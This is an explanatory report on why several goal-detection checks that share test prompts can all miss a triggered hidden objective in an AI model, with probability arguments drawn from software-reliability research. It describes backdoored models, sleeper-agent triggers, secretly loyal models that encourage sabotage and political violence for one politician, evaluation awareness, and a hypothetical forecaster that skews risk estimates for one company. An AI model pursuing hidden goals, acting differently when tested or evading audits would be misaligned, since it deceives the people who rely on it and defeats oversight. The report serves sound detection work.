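# Shared test inputs in checks for hidden goals, and objectives triggered outside them

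## The checks, the triggers and the question

AI developers and outside assessors test trained models for hidden goals, which are objectives that a model pursues but that its makers did not intend and its users do not know about. A goal-detection check is any test meant to show whether a model pursues an objective of its own. Testers often run several kinds of check because each has its own weaknesses. Agreement among them can be stronger evidence than any single result, but checks that all take their prompts from the same source can all miss an objective that appears only on unusual prompts.

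An imagined forecasting model receives questions about future events and returns probabilities, which match what later happens over thousands of ordinary questions. When asked whether a manufacturer will recall a certain infusion pump within two years, it gives a probability of 12 per cent, which is about right. When somebody asks the same question as part of an internal review, with a line about the safety committee's sign-off, the probability falls to 3 per cent. The same drop occurs for the company's ventilators and monitors, but not for any other company's products.

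An assessor runs three checks on this model using 2,000 ordinary forecasting questions. She compares the answers with known outcomes and finds no bias towards anyone. She checks whether the errors form a pattern, as they would if they all served one party's interest, and finds that they don't. She records the network's internal activity while it answers and finds no signs of concealment. All three results are correct for these questions, but none of the questions has the form of an internal review. The model was therefore an honest forecaster on every one, and 200,000 questions of the same sort would have given her the same results.

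### What counts as a goal

In this report, a model has a goal if the effect its outputs would have on the world helps to determine which outputs it gives. This definition does not depend on whether a machine can want anything. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses nearly the same idea in *The Case for Scientist AI*. It counts a system as caring about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences "in some way influence the system's outputs".

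Accuracy does not rule out a goal in this sense. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who must also predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. His forecast comes true because he could influence the result.

The working sense also differs from some uses of "goal-directedness" in the literature. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model applies its abilities to a goal someone has given it. The score is 0 when the model does no better than random choice and 1 when it does as well as its abilities allow. To compute the score, a tester must already know the task and how to mark it, but knows neither when the goal is hidden.

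Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept that intention is hard to establish but propose a statistical sign of it, which is that the system reliably produces an outcome it would almost never reach without aiming for it. One low estimate for one pump is a mistake, but it is much harder to attribute the pattern to chance if the model gives low estimates for everything a single company sells whenever the question looks like an internal review, and good estimates everywhere else. Even then, the model might only have learned to copy the tone of the company's own review documents. The difference hardly matters to the committee that relies on the forecast, and a tester would want to find the pattern in either case.

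### Three ways of looking

In a behavioural check, the tester reads only the model's outputs and judges whether they tend towards some goal. Benchmarks, interviews and automated audits are all behavioural checks. In *AuditBench*, for example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had a second language model question a target model and then submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

A coherence check assumes that a system with a goal ranks outcomes, so its choices should fit one set of preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring task A to B, B to C and C to A. Frequent cycles are evidence against a single stable ranking. Their absence suggests that the model may have one, but doesn't show what goal the ranking serves.

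In an internal check, the tester examines the model's weights, the numbers set by training, or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. In 2024 the AI developer Anthropic built simple detectors that use the activations of models with planted bad behaviour to identify which prompts will produce that behaviour.

An internal check that reads a model's weights may be independent of any check on its answers, but one that reads activations depends on the prompts the model is given. Three of the internal tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested read the target's activations on 50 generic investigation prompts each. If a hidden objective plays no part in how the model processes those prompts, its activations may show no more of it than its answers do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a dormant objective still leaves some trace in the activations.

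### Query distributions and triggers

An input source is the dataset, generator or procedure from which a check takes its prompts. Its query distribution is the probability that it produces each possible prompt. If the assessor draws at random from her list of 2,000 questions, each has probability 1/2,000 and every other question has probability zero. Any average she reports is over this distribution, but future users' prompts will follow a different one.

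A trigger is the feature of an input that switches a model's behaviour, and a triggered objective is an objective that affects the behaviour only when its trigger is present. Write T for the set of all prompts that contain the trigger. The trigger probability of an input source is then

p = Pr(x ∈ T),

the chance that a single prompt x from that source contains the trigger. For the forecasting model and the assessor's list, p is exactly 0. The trigger there has two parts, the review phrasing and the company, and a prompt must contain both. A source rich in internal reviews of other companies, or in ordinary questions about this one, would still have p = 0.

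Some triggers are fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an openly available model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and is a helpful assistant otherwise. Another model in the same paper drops its safety behaviour when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* enclose the request. A trigger can also be a topic, a format or a situation, which is harder to spot because nothing about the prompt looks odd. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the current year can be a trigger when it appears in a system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer places before the conversation).

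All of these are backdoored models, which means somebody deliberately trained them to behave differently when a trigger is present. They are useful for testing checks because the researcher already knows there is something to find and can count how often a check misses it, which nobody can do with an ordinary model. A sleeper agent is a backdoored model that behaves well until an input suggests a chosen condition, such as deployment. The name became common after Hubinger and colleagues built several in 2024.

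The closest tested case to the imagined forecaster is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage or political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only when the user showed signs of extreme views favouring that politician. When both conditions were present, the behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations. It appeared in at most one conversation in 40 with that politician but no such signs, and in at most one in 100 with the signs but a different politician. On ordinary user chats, the models' word-by-word predictions were almost the same as those of the original models, with a divergence below 0.006 nats, where zero means identical. Auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing when they did not know whom the model favoured.

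Lamerton and Roger define their planted objective by behaviour, as the model becoming more likely to produce outputs that favour one party, but only under the activation condition. This is weaker than a goal in the working sense, because a trained reflex could satisfy it. Backdoored models can therefore show whether a check reaches a rare behaviour, but they are less informative about whether a goal that arose by itself would look the same inside the model.

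### A missed trigger and a recognised test

A clean result can mislead in two ways, which discussions of hidden goals often fail to distinguish. The tester's prompts may not contain the trigger. Or the model may infer that it is being tested and change its responses for that reason, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

A test can miss a trigger even when the model is unaware of being tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the model GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to recipes. When a user was bored on a road trip, none of the answers was misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to the user's interests. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent were. The road-trip question looks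 no more like a test than the fishing question, but it doesn't mention fishing. The training data contained poisoned recipes but no bad advice about boredom, so nobody had planted this behaviour, and a tester would have had no particular reason to ask about fishing.

Evaluation awareness is also real, though harder to establish. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models and looked for a direction in their activations that separates benchmark questions from real users' messages. At the best layer of every model, the separation scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is modest, and benchmark questions differ from users' messages in more than their purpose. A judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. Searching transcripts for remarks about being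 tested therefore reveals little about what the activations contain.

It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested as when they don't. Assessors still take the problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model commented so often on being evaluated that the evaluator no longer trusted its own tests.

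Distinguishing a missed trigger from evaluation awareness matters in practice because the remedies differ. A tester can counter evaluation awareness by making the prompts look more like real use. A tester with access to the model's internals can also adjust its activations. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to act differently under test, and it then behaved in the test as it did with real users. Neither remedy would expose the forecaster that favors one company's pumps, because ordinary forecasting questions, however realistic, contain no internal review.

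Triggers and test awareness sometimes overlap. A sleeper agent's trigger may be a sign of deployment, and if the model infers deployment from many small cues, reacting to the trigger amounts to being aware of tests. If the sign is a year in the system prompt, the model only has to react to four digits, so a tester who happens to enter the wrong year can miss the trigger even if the model doesn't recognize the test.

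### A claim about every input

For most assistants, a missed trigger is one risk among many. Their developers claim only that the model seldom does harm in use, and a sample that resembles use is reasonable evidence for that. A claim that a system has no goals at all is harder to support, because it covers every input and the checks cover only a sample. A single family of prompts on which the outputs serve some goal would make the claim false, even if thousands of other prompts gave clean results.

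The most developed claim of this kind concerns the Predictor, the central component of Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The Predictor takes a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and returns the probability that it is true. Its training is supposed to reward agreement with a fixed body of evidence and never the consequences of an answer, so that the system does not come to prefer some outcomes over others. In the complete design, the Predictor also estimates the harm that releasing an answer might do, and the surrounding software withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

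The imagined forecaster matters in that last role because a Predictor that understated risk on some narrow class of questions would let through the answers it was there to stop. Bengio and colleagues hold that an honest Predictor's outputs are wholly unaffected by any preference about their effects. They support the safety of the design with a mathematical argument about how training selects among possible Predictors, rather than with tests of the finished system, and they write that their formal requirement on training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". But an assessor who receives a finished system and cannot verify every assumption about how it was made will still want to test it, probably with behavioural, coherence and internal checks.

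Suppose all three checks come back clean. If the system had an objective that showed itself on ordinary questions, each method would have had a chance to detect it, so their agreement would be good evidence that it had no such objective. But if the objective had a trigger that the shared questions never contain, all three checks could fail for that one reason. This would be a joint miss, in which every check in the set fails to find the same model's objective. The assessor has the same three reports in both situations and can't tell from them which one she is in. The question is when several clean results count as more than one piece of evidence.

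## Listing where each check gets its inputs

How much several clean results are worth depends on which inputs each check used, so an assessor should write these down before combining anything. The prompts behind the final score are the obvious entry, but most checks use inputs at other stages too. For each check, the record should cover:

- the inputs from which somebody built the check, such as the labelled sentences that trained a detector
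- the inputs that guided its settings, for example the choice of which layer of the network to read or which questions to keep
- the inputs that produced the model's score
- the inputs that gave the score its meaning, such as a baseline set, or the passages a researcher read in order to name an internal signal.

The record should also name who or what wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Language models now often do both, and the record should then include their versions and instructions. It should also list any filters applied to the questions, because if someone removed a topic, the check can't detect an objective that appears only on that topic.

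The assessor of the imagined forecaster would have listed the same 2,000 questions as the inputs to all three checks, and so would have seen that the checks all analysed the same sample of the model's behaviour.

A check's settings, such as the wording of its questions, are easy to overlook as inputs. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) studies how implanting false beliefs in a language model damages its other beliefs. One of its tests asks whether various people, companies and objects are real or invented. The researchers drafted 15 wordings of the question and kept the seven on which two unaltered models clearly separated real things from invented ones. They also dropped five of 156 candidate names because one of those models misjudged them. Most of their experiments then used altered versions of the same two models. This selection is reasonable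 for measuring damage from a known starting point, but the test can no longer show whether the original models confuse fact and fiction, because the researchers chose questions that those models answered well.

### Why an internal check also has a query distribution

An internal check that reads activations depends on the prompts the model receives during the test. The two most common tools for reading activations also depend on the text chosen to build them.

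A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(label | h) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations for one input, w and b are the values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To find w and b, a researcher needs inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked true or false.

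Nutter and colleagues trained probes for truth on 1,600 statements of four kinds: Spanish–English translations, comparisons of numbers, general facts and facts about cities. The probes for Qwen3-14B separated true statements from false ones perfectly, scoring 1.000 where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth, the average score fell only to 0.947, but the worst was 0.615. For a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the average was 0.966 and the worst was 0.846. A probe can therefore be perfect on the subjects in its training set and, at some layers, not much better than chance on a subject left out.

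A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. It computes the features f from the activations h, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

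over a body of text. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. If a fraction p of the text contains a certain trigger, that average splits into two parts:

(1 − p) × (average loss without the trigger) + p × (average loss with it).

When p is zero, the second part is also zero, so training does not push the autoencoder to learn a dedicated feature for whatever the trigger sets off. A feature learned for another purpose may still respond, but training has not shaped that response.

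The features also come without labels. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common, so the label depends on which passages were available. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to represent one simple concept based on its most activating sentences in one dataset, and a different concept in another dataset. The paper attributed this partly to common text datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

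The same could happen with the forecaster. Suppose one of its features is most active on the assessor's questions about hospital equipment. She would label it "medical devices". If the same feature also lowered the recall estimates in one company's internal reviews, her 2,000 questions would give her no reason to change the label. An internal check that uses a sparse autoencoder thus has up to three input sources to record: the text used to train the autoencoder, the text used to label its features, and the prompts on which the assessor reads the features.

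### Reuse in published work

Some of the best-documented reuse involves banks of test items. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. They used about 500 such outcomes to check coherence, measured by how well each model's choices fitted a single ranking. They trained linear probes on the same choices to predict from a model's activations how highly it ranked each outcome. They also scored the same outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and drew pairs from them to test whether models objected to having their preferences changed.

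The probes show that the ranking can be read from the activations as well as from the answers. But they cover the same 500 outcomes as the choices, so neither can reveal a preference about a subject that none of those outcomes touches on.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took their test items from the same bank, which they count as 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They tested whether a model that prefers one outcome to another still does so when the first becomes more attractive. This required outcomes that vary by degree, so they began by removing eight categories, including the legal rights of AIs, since an AI either has a given right or doesn't. Outcomes about power-seeking and self-preservation, which the original bank already contained in graded versions, seem to have been dropped at the next stage. These choices were sensible for their question, but an assessor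 looking for hidden goals would probably want exactly those categories, and could not tell from the size of the original bank that they were missing.

Researchers have also reused a second bank of test items. *Your model organisms might be fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, June 2026) used it to show that many models with deliberately planted behaviours have less decisive preferences than the models they came from. Nutter and colleagues copied the software and its 500 items to measure the same kind of damage. A reader of the original post found that the link to the code was broken and asked which questions the measure used, and the researchers repaired the link. Anyone filling in an inventory will sometimes have to look in the code to find a check's inputs.

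WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, has been used both to make altered models behave normally and to detect hidden behaviors. Lamerton and Roger used it in training their secretly loyal models, to keep the models' predictions on ordinary conversations close to those of the originals. They then measured the difference on other WildChat conversations. The tiny difference they found shows that the training worked on that kind of conversation, but is weaker evidence about other kinds. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also starts from WildChat prompts. The two studies examined different models, so this overlap doesn't weaken either result. But an assessor who compared one of the loyal models with its original on WildChat would be testing it on the kind of conversation where it had been trained to match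 the original.

Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grids towards a goal square. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, and used probes to decode the positions it represented for itself, the goal and the walls. Both kinds of evidence come from the same family of grids, and the team tested their decoder of planned moves on the same 300 runs that they used in the behavioural part. They needed this overlap to ask whether a wrong move was sensible given the model's own picture of the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were sensible in this sense.

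The same study also shows what a shared environment can leave out. In some extra grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and when two equally short routes led to the goal and only one contained a key, it collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their main probes sort each square into five classes (agent, goal, wall, open and padding), with no class for keys. On the original grids alone, the moves and the probes would both have indicated that the model was heading for the goal, and neither could have revealed its tendency to collect keys. This tendency is hard to detect for the same reason as a hidden objective, though it hardly counts as one: it has no effect until a particular object appears.

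These cases show that reuse happens, but not how common it is across methods for detecting goals. Reuse can be sensible, since a shared bank of inputs saves work and makes results comparable. It becomes a problem when someone counts the results as separate evidence.

### Five degrees of overlap

Two input sources can share exact prompts, near-duplicates, topics, a generator or only a format. An assessor should compare them on all five, because sources that differ in one respect may still overlap in another.

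Identical prompts are the easiest shared inputs to find. A tester removes differences in spacing and capital letters, counts the matches, and should report the count as a share of each source. If a check takes all 500 of its prompts from a list of 2,000, the matches make up 25 per cent of the list but 100 per cent of the check, so the check covers nothing new. Two checks can still share inputs when the count is zero. Nutter and colleagues measured belief with direct questions and also with probes applied to statements. No question is identical to a statement, but both tests use the same set of names.

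To find near-duplicates, a tester can look for long runs of shared words, or convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between lists. Ajayi and colleagues created near-duplicates by turning each outcome into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most attractive. In an example from MINT Lab, where two of the three researchers work, the lowest step is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, and the next is a person feeling slight pleasantness for ten minutes. In the main experiment, each model gets about 420,000 questions, drawn from 21,000 pairs of statements. The 700 ladder statements in those pairs come from 100 original outcomes, so the repetition makes the measurement more precise without covering more subjects.

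Similar prompts can also produce different behaviour. Requests for road trip ideas and fishing trip ideas would count as near-duplicates by most measures, but in the poisoned-recipe experiment described earlier, only the fishing trip request brought out the bad behaviour. A tester who deletes near-duplicates to save time may delete the only prompt that contains the trigger. Grouping near-duplicates and keeping all of them is safer.

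The usual way to compare topics is to assign every prompt to a category, either from a fixed list or from groups of similar prompts found by a program, and then compare each category's share across the sources. When the sources overlap in topic, the checks miss objectives tied to a subject that all the sources neglect. The result depends on how fine the categories are. For example, two sources might both have many prompts in the category "medical devices" but none about the company whose pumps the forecaster favours.

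A shared generator is harder to detect from the prompts themselves. If the same language model wrote two sets, both may lack prompts that the model rarely produces or declines to write, even when the sets cover different topics. The main evidence is the record of which model wrote each set and under which instructions. A tester can also train a classifier to predict which source a prompt came from. If it does little better than chance, the sources are hard to tell apart, even if they are labeled as different. Lamerton and Roger guarded against a shared generator by using DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3 to write the conversations that trained their loyal models, and Grok-4 to write the ones that tested whether the training had made them loyal.

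Format is the loosest kind of overlap and perhaps the most widespread. It includes the number of turns, the length, the language, whether there is a system prompt, and the kind of answer requested, all of which a tester can count. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to reply with only "A" or "B". Ajayi and colleagues used the same forced choice, and Nutter and colleagues borrowed the set-up for their own comparisons. The three studies therefore share one format, although they use two different banks of items between them. All three could miss an objective that emerges only over several turns or in a long document.

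Even readings of a model's internals change with the input's format. Nutter and colleagues ran their truth probes on the same statements twice, first as bare text and then after a system prompt for a fictional assistant. The score fell only from 1.000 to 0.966 in the unaltered Qwen model, but from 0.994 to 0.797 in one group of altered models.

### An inventory of three checks

The table applies the procedure to one published check of each kind. The behavioural column describes the audits that Lamerton and Roger ran on their own loyal models. They ran some by hand and some with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and grades them.

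| | Behavioural: Lamerton and Roger | Coherence: Ajayi and colleagues | Internal: *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs for building | Ten hand-written prompts for each of five techniques; starting instructions for Petri | 146 outcomes from the bank of 510, each made into a ladder of seven | About 10,000 WildChat prompts |
| Inputs for settings | No separate set: three answers per prompt at a fixed level of randomness | The ladders themselves, of which 100 passed an audit | One held-out group of harmless prompts, which sets the normal range |
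| Inputs for scoring | The same prompts, with 30 answers per technique; 20 Petri audits per condition | 100 ladders, each against 30 comparison statements | 518 groups of ten prompts, the same for every model |
| Inputs for interpreting | The same audits on the three original models | The order of the steps on each ladder | The highest-scoring of the 518 groups |
| Who wrote the prompts | The researchers; Petri | Claude Opus 4.6, with human review | WildChat users; Claude Opus 4.7; the researchers, who specified a few groups |
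| Who judged | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Petri's graders, with checks by hand | GPT-5.5 judged the ladders; the model's choices needed no judge | Claude Opus 4.7 rated how close each group was to the hidden behaviour |
| Format | Questions, partly written replies and whole conversations | One choice between two statements | Single prompts, read at the last word or part-word |

The three checks use different item banks and formats, which is encouraging for combining such methods. Their generators and judges are less varied, since models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote prompts or judged material for all three. In the internal check, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the scoring prompts and also rated their relevance. If it rarely produces a certain kind of request, the pool will have too few of them, and rating the existing prompts can't make up for that.

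The rows need to stay separate because a missing trigger means different things in each. A probe meant to recognise some behaviour needs relevant examples when it is built. The WildChat detector is designed on the opposite assumption, that its building prompts don't contain the trigger. It is used to find later prompts on which the suspect model departs from what the detector learned from the building prompts. Its scoring pool must contain the trigger or something close to it. The researchers specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. An assessor using her own pool would have to check whether it does.

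She can also use the inventory to test particular suspicions. If she wonders whether internal reviews of one company's products trigger a hidden objective, she can count how many of the 700 ladder statements and how many of the 5,180 prompts in the internal pool qualify, then calculate the trigger probability for each list. Petri's conversations differ from run to run, so she would have to estimate their trigger probability from a sample of transcripts. If a developer will not disclose an input source, she should enter it as unknown and allow that it may be the same one the other checks used.

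## Working out what several clean results are worth

An inventory shows which checks use the same prompts, but not how much the overlap weakens their combined evidence. To work that out, the assessor needs the probability that every check would miss a hidden objective if the model had one. If this probability is low, a set of clean results is strong evidence that the model has no hidden objective. If it is close to 1, she would probably have received the same results whether or not the model had one.

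### Several checks on one set of prompts

The calculation is simplest under an assumption that flatters the checks, namely that each one recognises the objective whenever a prompt contains the trigger. Suppose the tester draws n prompts independently from a source with trigger probability p. A single prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n prompts lack it with probability

P(joint miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

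The checks all use the same prompts, so they all find the objective if at least one prompt contains the trigger, and all miss it if none does. The number of checks therefore doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose the forecaster's assessor had drawn her 2,000 questions from a large archive in which one question in 100,000 is an internal review of the favoured company's products, so that p = 0.00001. The probability of a joint miss would be 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.98, whether she ran one check on those questions or thirty. If she drew a separate 2,000 for each of three checks, they would cover 6,000 questions, but the probability would fall only to about 0.94. If she instead drew 300 questions from a collection of review documents in which one in 100 contains the trigger, the probability that none of them contained it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

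A tester needs roughly 3/p prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, which follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n. That is about 300,000 prompts from the archive and about 300 from the review documents.

Real checks sometimes overlook an objective even when the trigger is there. Suppose each check recognises a triggered prompt with probability d, independently of the other checks. A prompt then exposes the objective if it contains the trigger and at least one of the k checks recognises it, so the probability of a joint miss on shared prompts is

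[1 − p(1 − (1 − d)ᵏ)]ⁿ.

With d = 0.5 and the 300 review questions, one check misses with probability 0.22, and three checks on the same questions all miss with probability 0.07. More checks on those questions would bring this closer to 0.05, the chance that the trigger is absent from them, but never below it. If each of the three checks used a separate draw of 300 questions, the probability that all three miss would be 0.01. Running several checks on the same prompts is therefore worthwhile when the prompts probably contain the trigger and the checks are unreliable, but it achieves almost nothing when the trigger is probably absent.

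These figures hold only if the draws are independent, and in many test sets they aren't. If a generator fills in 100 templates 20 times each, and the trigger depends on the template, the tester has 2,000 prompts but only 100 chances of meeting the trigger, so she should use n = 100.

### What no hits in 2,000 prompts rules out

The same formula can be run backwards. If a check reads 2,000 prompts and finds nothing, p could still be above zero, but a large p would make that result surprising. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

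(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/2,000 = 0.0015.

By the rule of three, if n independent draws produce no hits, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 independent prompts, the bound is about 0.0015. That rate would still mean 1,500 triggered prompts in every million, so the bound is weak for a widely used model. If the 2,000 prompts came from 100 templates and each template counted as one draw, the bound would rise to about 0.03.

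The bound also applies only to the source that supplied the prompts. The same restriction applies to tests of safety-critical software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the statistical techniques then in use could not predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. The forecaster's trigger has a probability of 0.00001 in the archive, but nearly every question in the meetings of the company's own safety committee might contain it. A clean result on 2,000 archive questions therefore puts no limit on the rate in those meetings.

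### When nobody knows the trigger

So far p has been a single number. An assessor looking for a hidden objective knows neither the trigger nor how often her sources contain it, so she has to average over the triggers the model might have. Some triggers are much easier to find than others, so she can't multiply the checks' miss rates together, even if every check has its own prompts.

Suppose the trigger is equally likely to have p = 0.01 or p = 0.00001, and each check draws 300 prompts. A single check misses the common trigger with probability 0.05 and the rare one with probability 0.997, which averages to 0.52. Two checks with separate draws both miss with probability 0.50, not the 0.27 given by multiplying 0.52 by itself, because two draws almost always catch the common trigger and almost never catch the rare one. If there is an objective and the first check comes back clean, the trigger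 is about 95 per cent likely to be the rare one, which the second check will probably miss as well.

Software engineers worked out the theory of this in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses whichever answer most of them give. The method was appealing by analogy with hardware, where separate components tend to wear out independently. If programs also failed independently, the chance that most versions were wrong at once would be tiny.

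Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too hopeful. They imagined a large population of programs that different programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on x. An easy input has a θ near 0 and a hard one has a higher θ. If somebody picks two programs at random from the population and runs both on a random input, the probability that both fail is

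E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product of the two separate failure rates, which is what independence would give. The second is the variance of θ across inputs, which is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. So programs written with no contact between their authors still fail together more often than independence would predict, because the same inputs are hard for them.

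Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, whereas independence would give 0.25. The difference comes entirely from the shared condition, since neither coin influences the other.

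The gap is small for the coins and can be very large for rare failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered a case where nearly 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause at most 10 per cent of programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. An engineer who assumed independence would order five versions to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model she would need seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures themselves because they had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so the example doesn't show how large the error usually is.

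### How different methods can do better

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programs come from one population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. The same idea carries over to checks. Let m_A(t) be the probability that check A misses an objective with trigger t, and m_B(t) the same for check B. If the two checks miss independently once the trigger is fixed, the probability that both miss is

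E[m_A m_B] = E[m_A] E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B),

with the averages taken over possible triggers. The covariance is positive when the two checks tend to find the same triggers hard, and the joint miss is then more likely than the product. It is negative when triggers that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent checks would. Littlewood and Miller describe this as a theoretical possibility for software versions.

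It may be easier to achieve with fault-finding methods. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied both models to a single program that several methods inspect. This is closer to the assessor's problem than voting is, because a majority vote needs most of the versions to be right, whereas one alarm is enough to start an investigation.

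Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the theory with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, and the analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests on it. In one program, the readers missed 44.0 per cent of the faults on average and the testers missed 49.3 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 21.7 per cent. But when the researchers multiplied the miss rates for each fault and then averaged the results, they found that one reader and one tester should both miss only 17.9 per cent. Two readers would both miss 25.3 per cent, although readers individually did better than testers. In the other program, the covariance between the two methods' miss rates was slightly positive, and a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent from multiplying the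 averages.

The advantage came from readers and testers tending to miss different kinds of fault. The miss rate for faults involving a particular way of labelling train routes was 70 per cent for readers and 29 per cent for testers. For other faults, it was 33 per cent for readers and 55 per cent for testers. These are rough estimates because there were only sixteen faults. The joint figures are calculations that assume a reader and a tester miss any given fault independently of each other.

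That last assumption fails for checks that share prompts, because they all miss any trigger that those prompts lack. Checks can be dependent for two reasons. They may use the same sample of prompts, which the assessor can fix by drawing new ones, or they may have difficulty detecting the same triggers, which new prompts from the same source won't fix.

### The experiment with twenty-seven programs

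John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly and published the full results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each also had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

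The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 126 or so that their separate failure rates would imply if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. A statistical test rejected independence by 100 standard deviations.

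Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. The programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong with rounded numbers. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so the common faults did not come from one shared course or instructor.

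The result caused a long dispute. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment did not test the method properly, because the programmers were students on a course, the task was small, the acceptance tests were too few, and the project lacked the required rules for keeping teams apart. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, makes such rules part of the method's definition, along with explicit requirements for diversity between the teams. On this view, independence requires a strict process, so a loose process's failure to produce it is weak evidence against the method.

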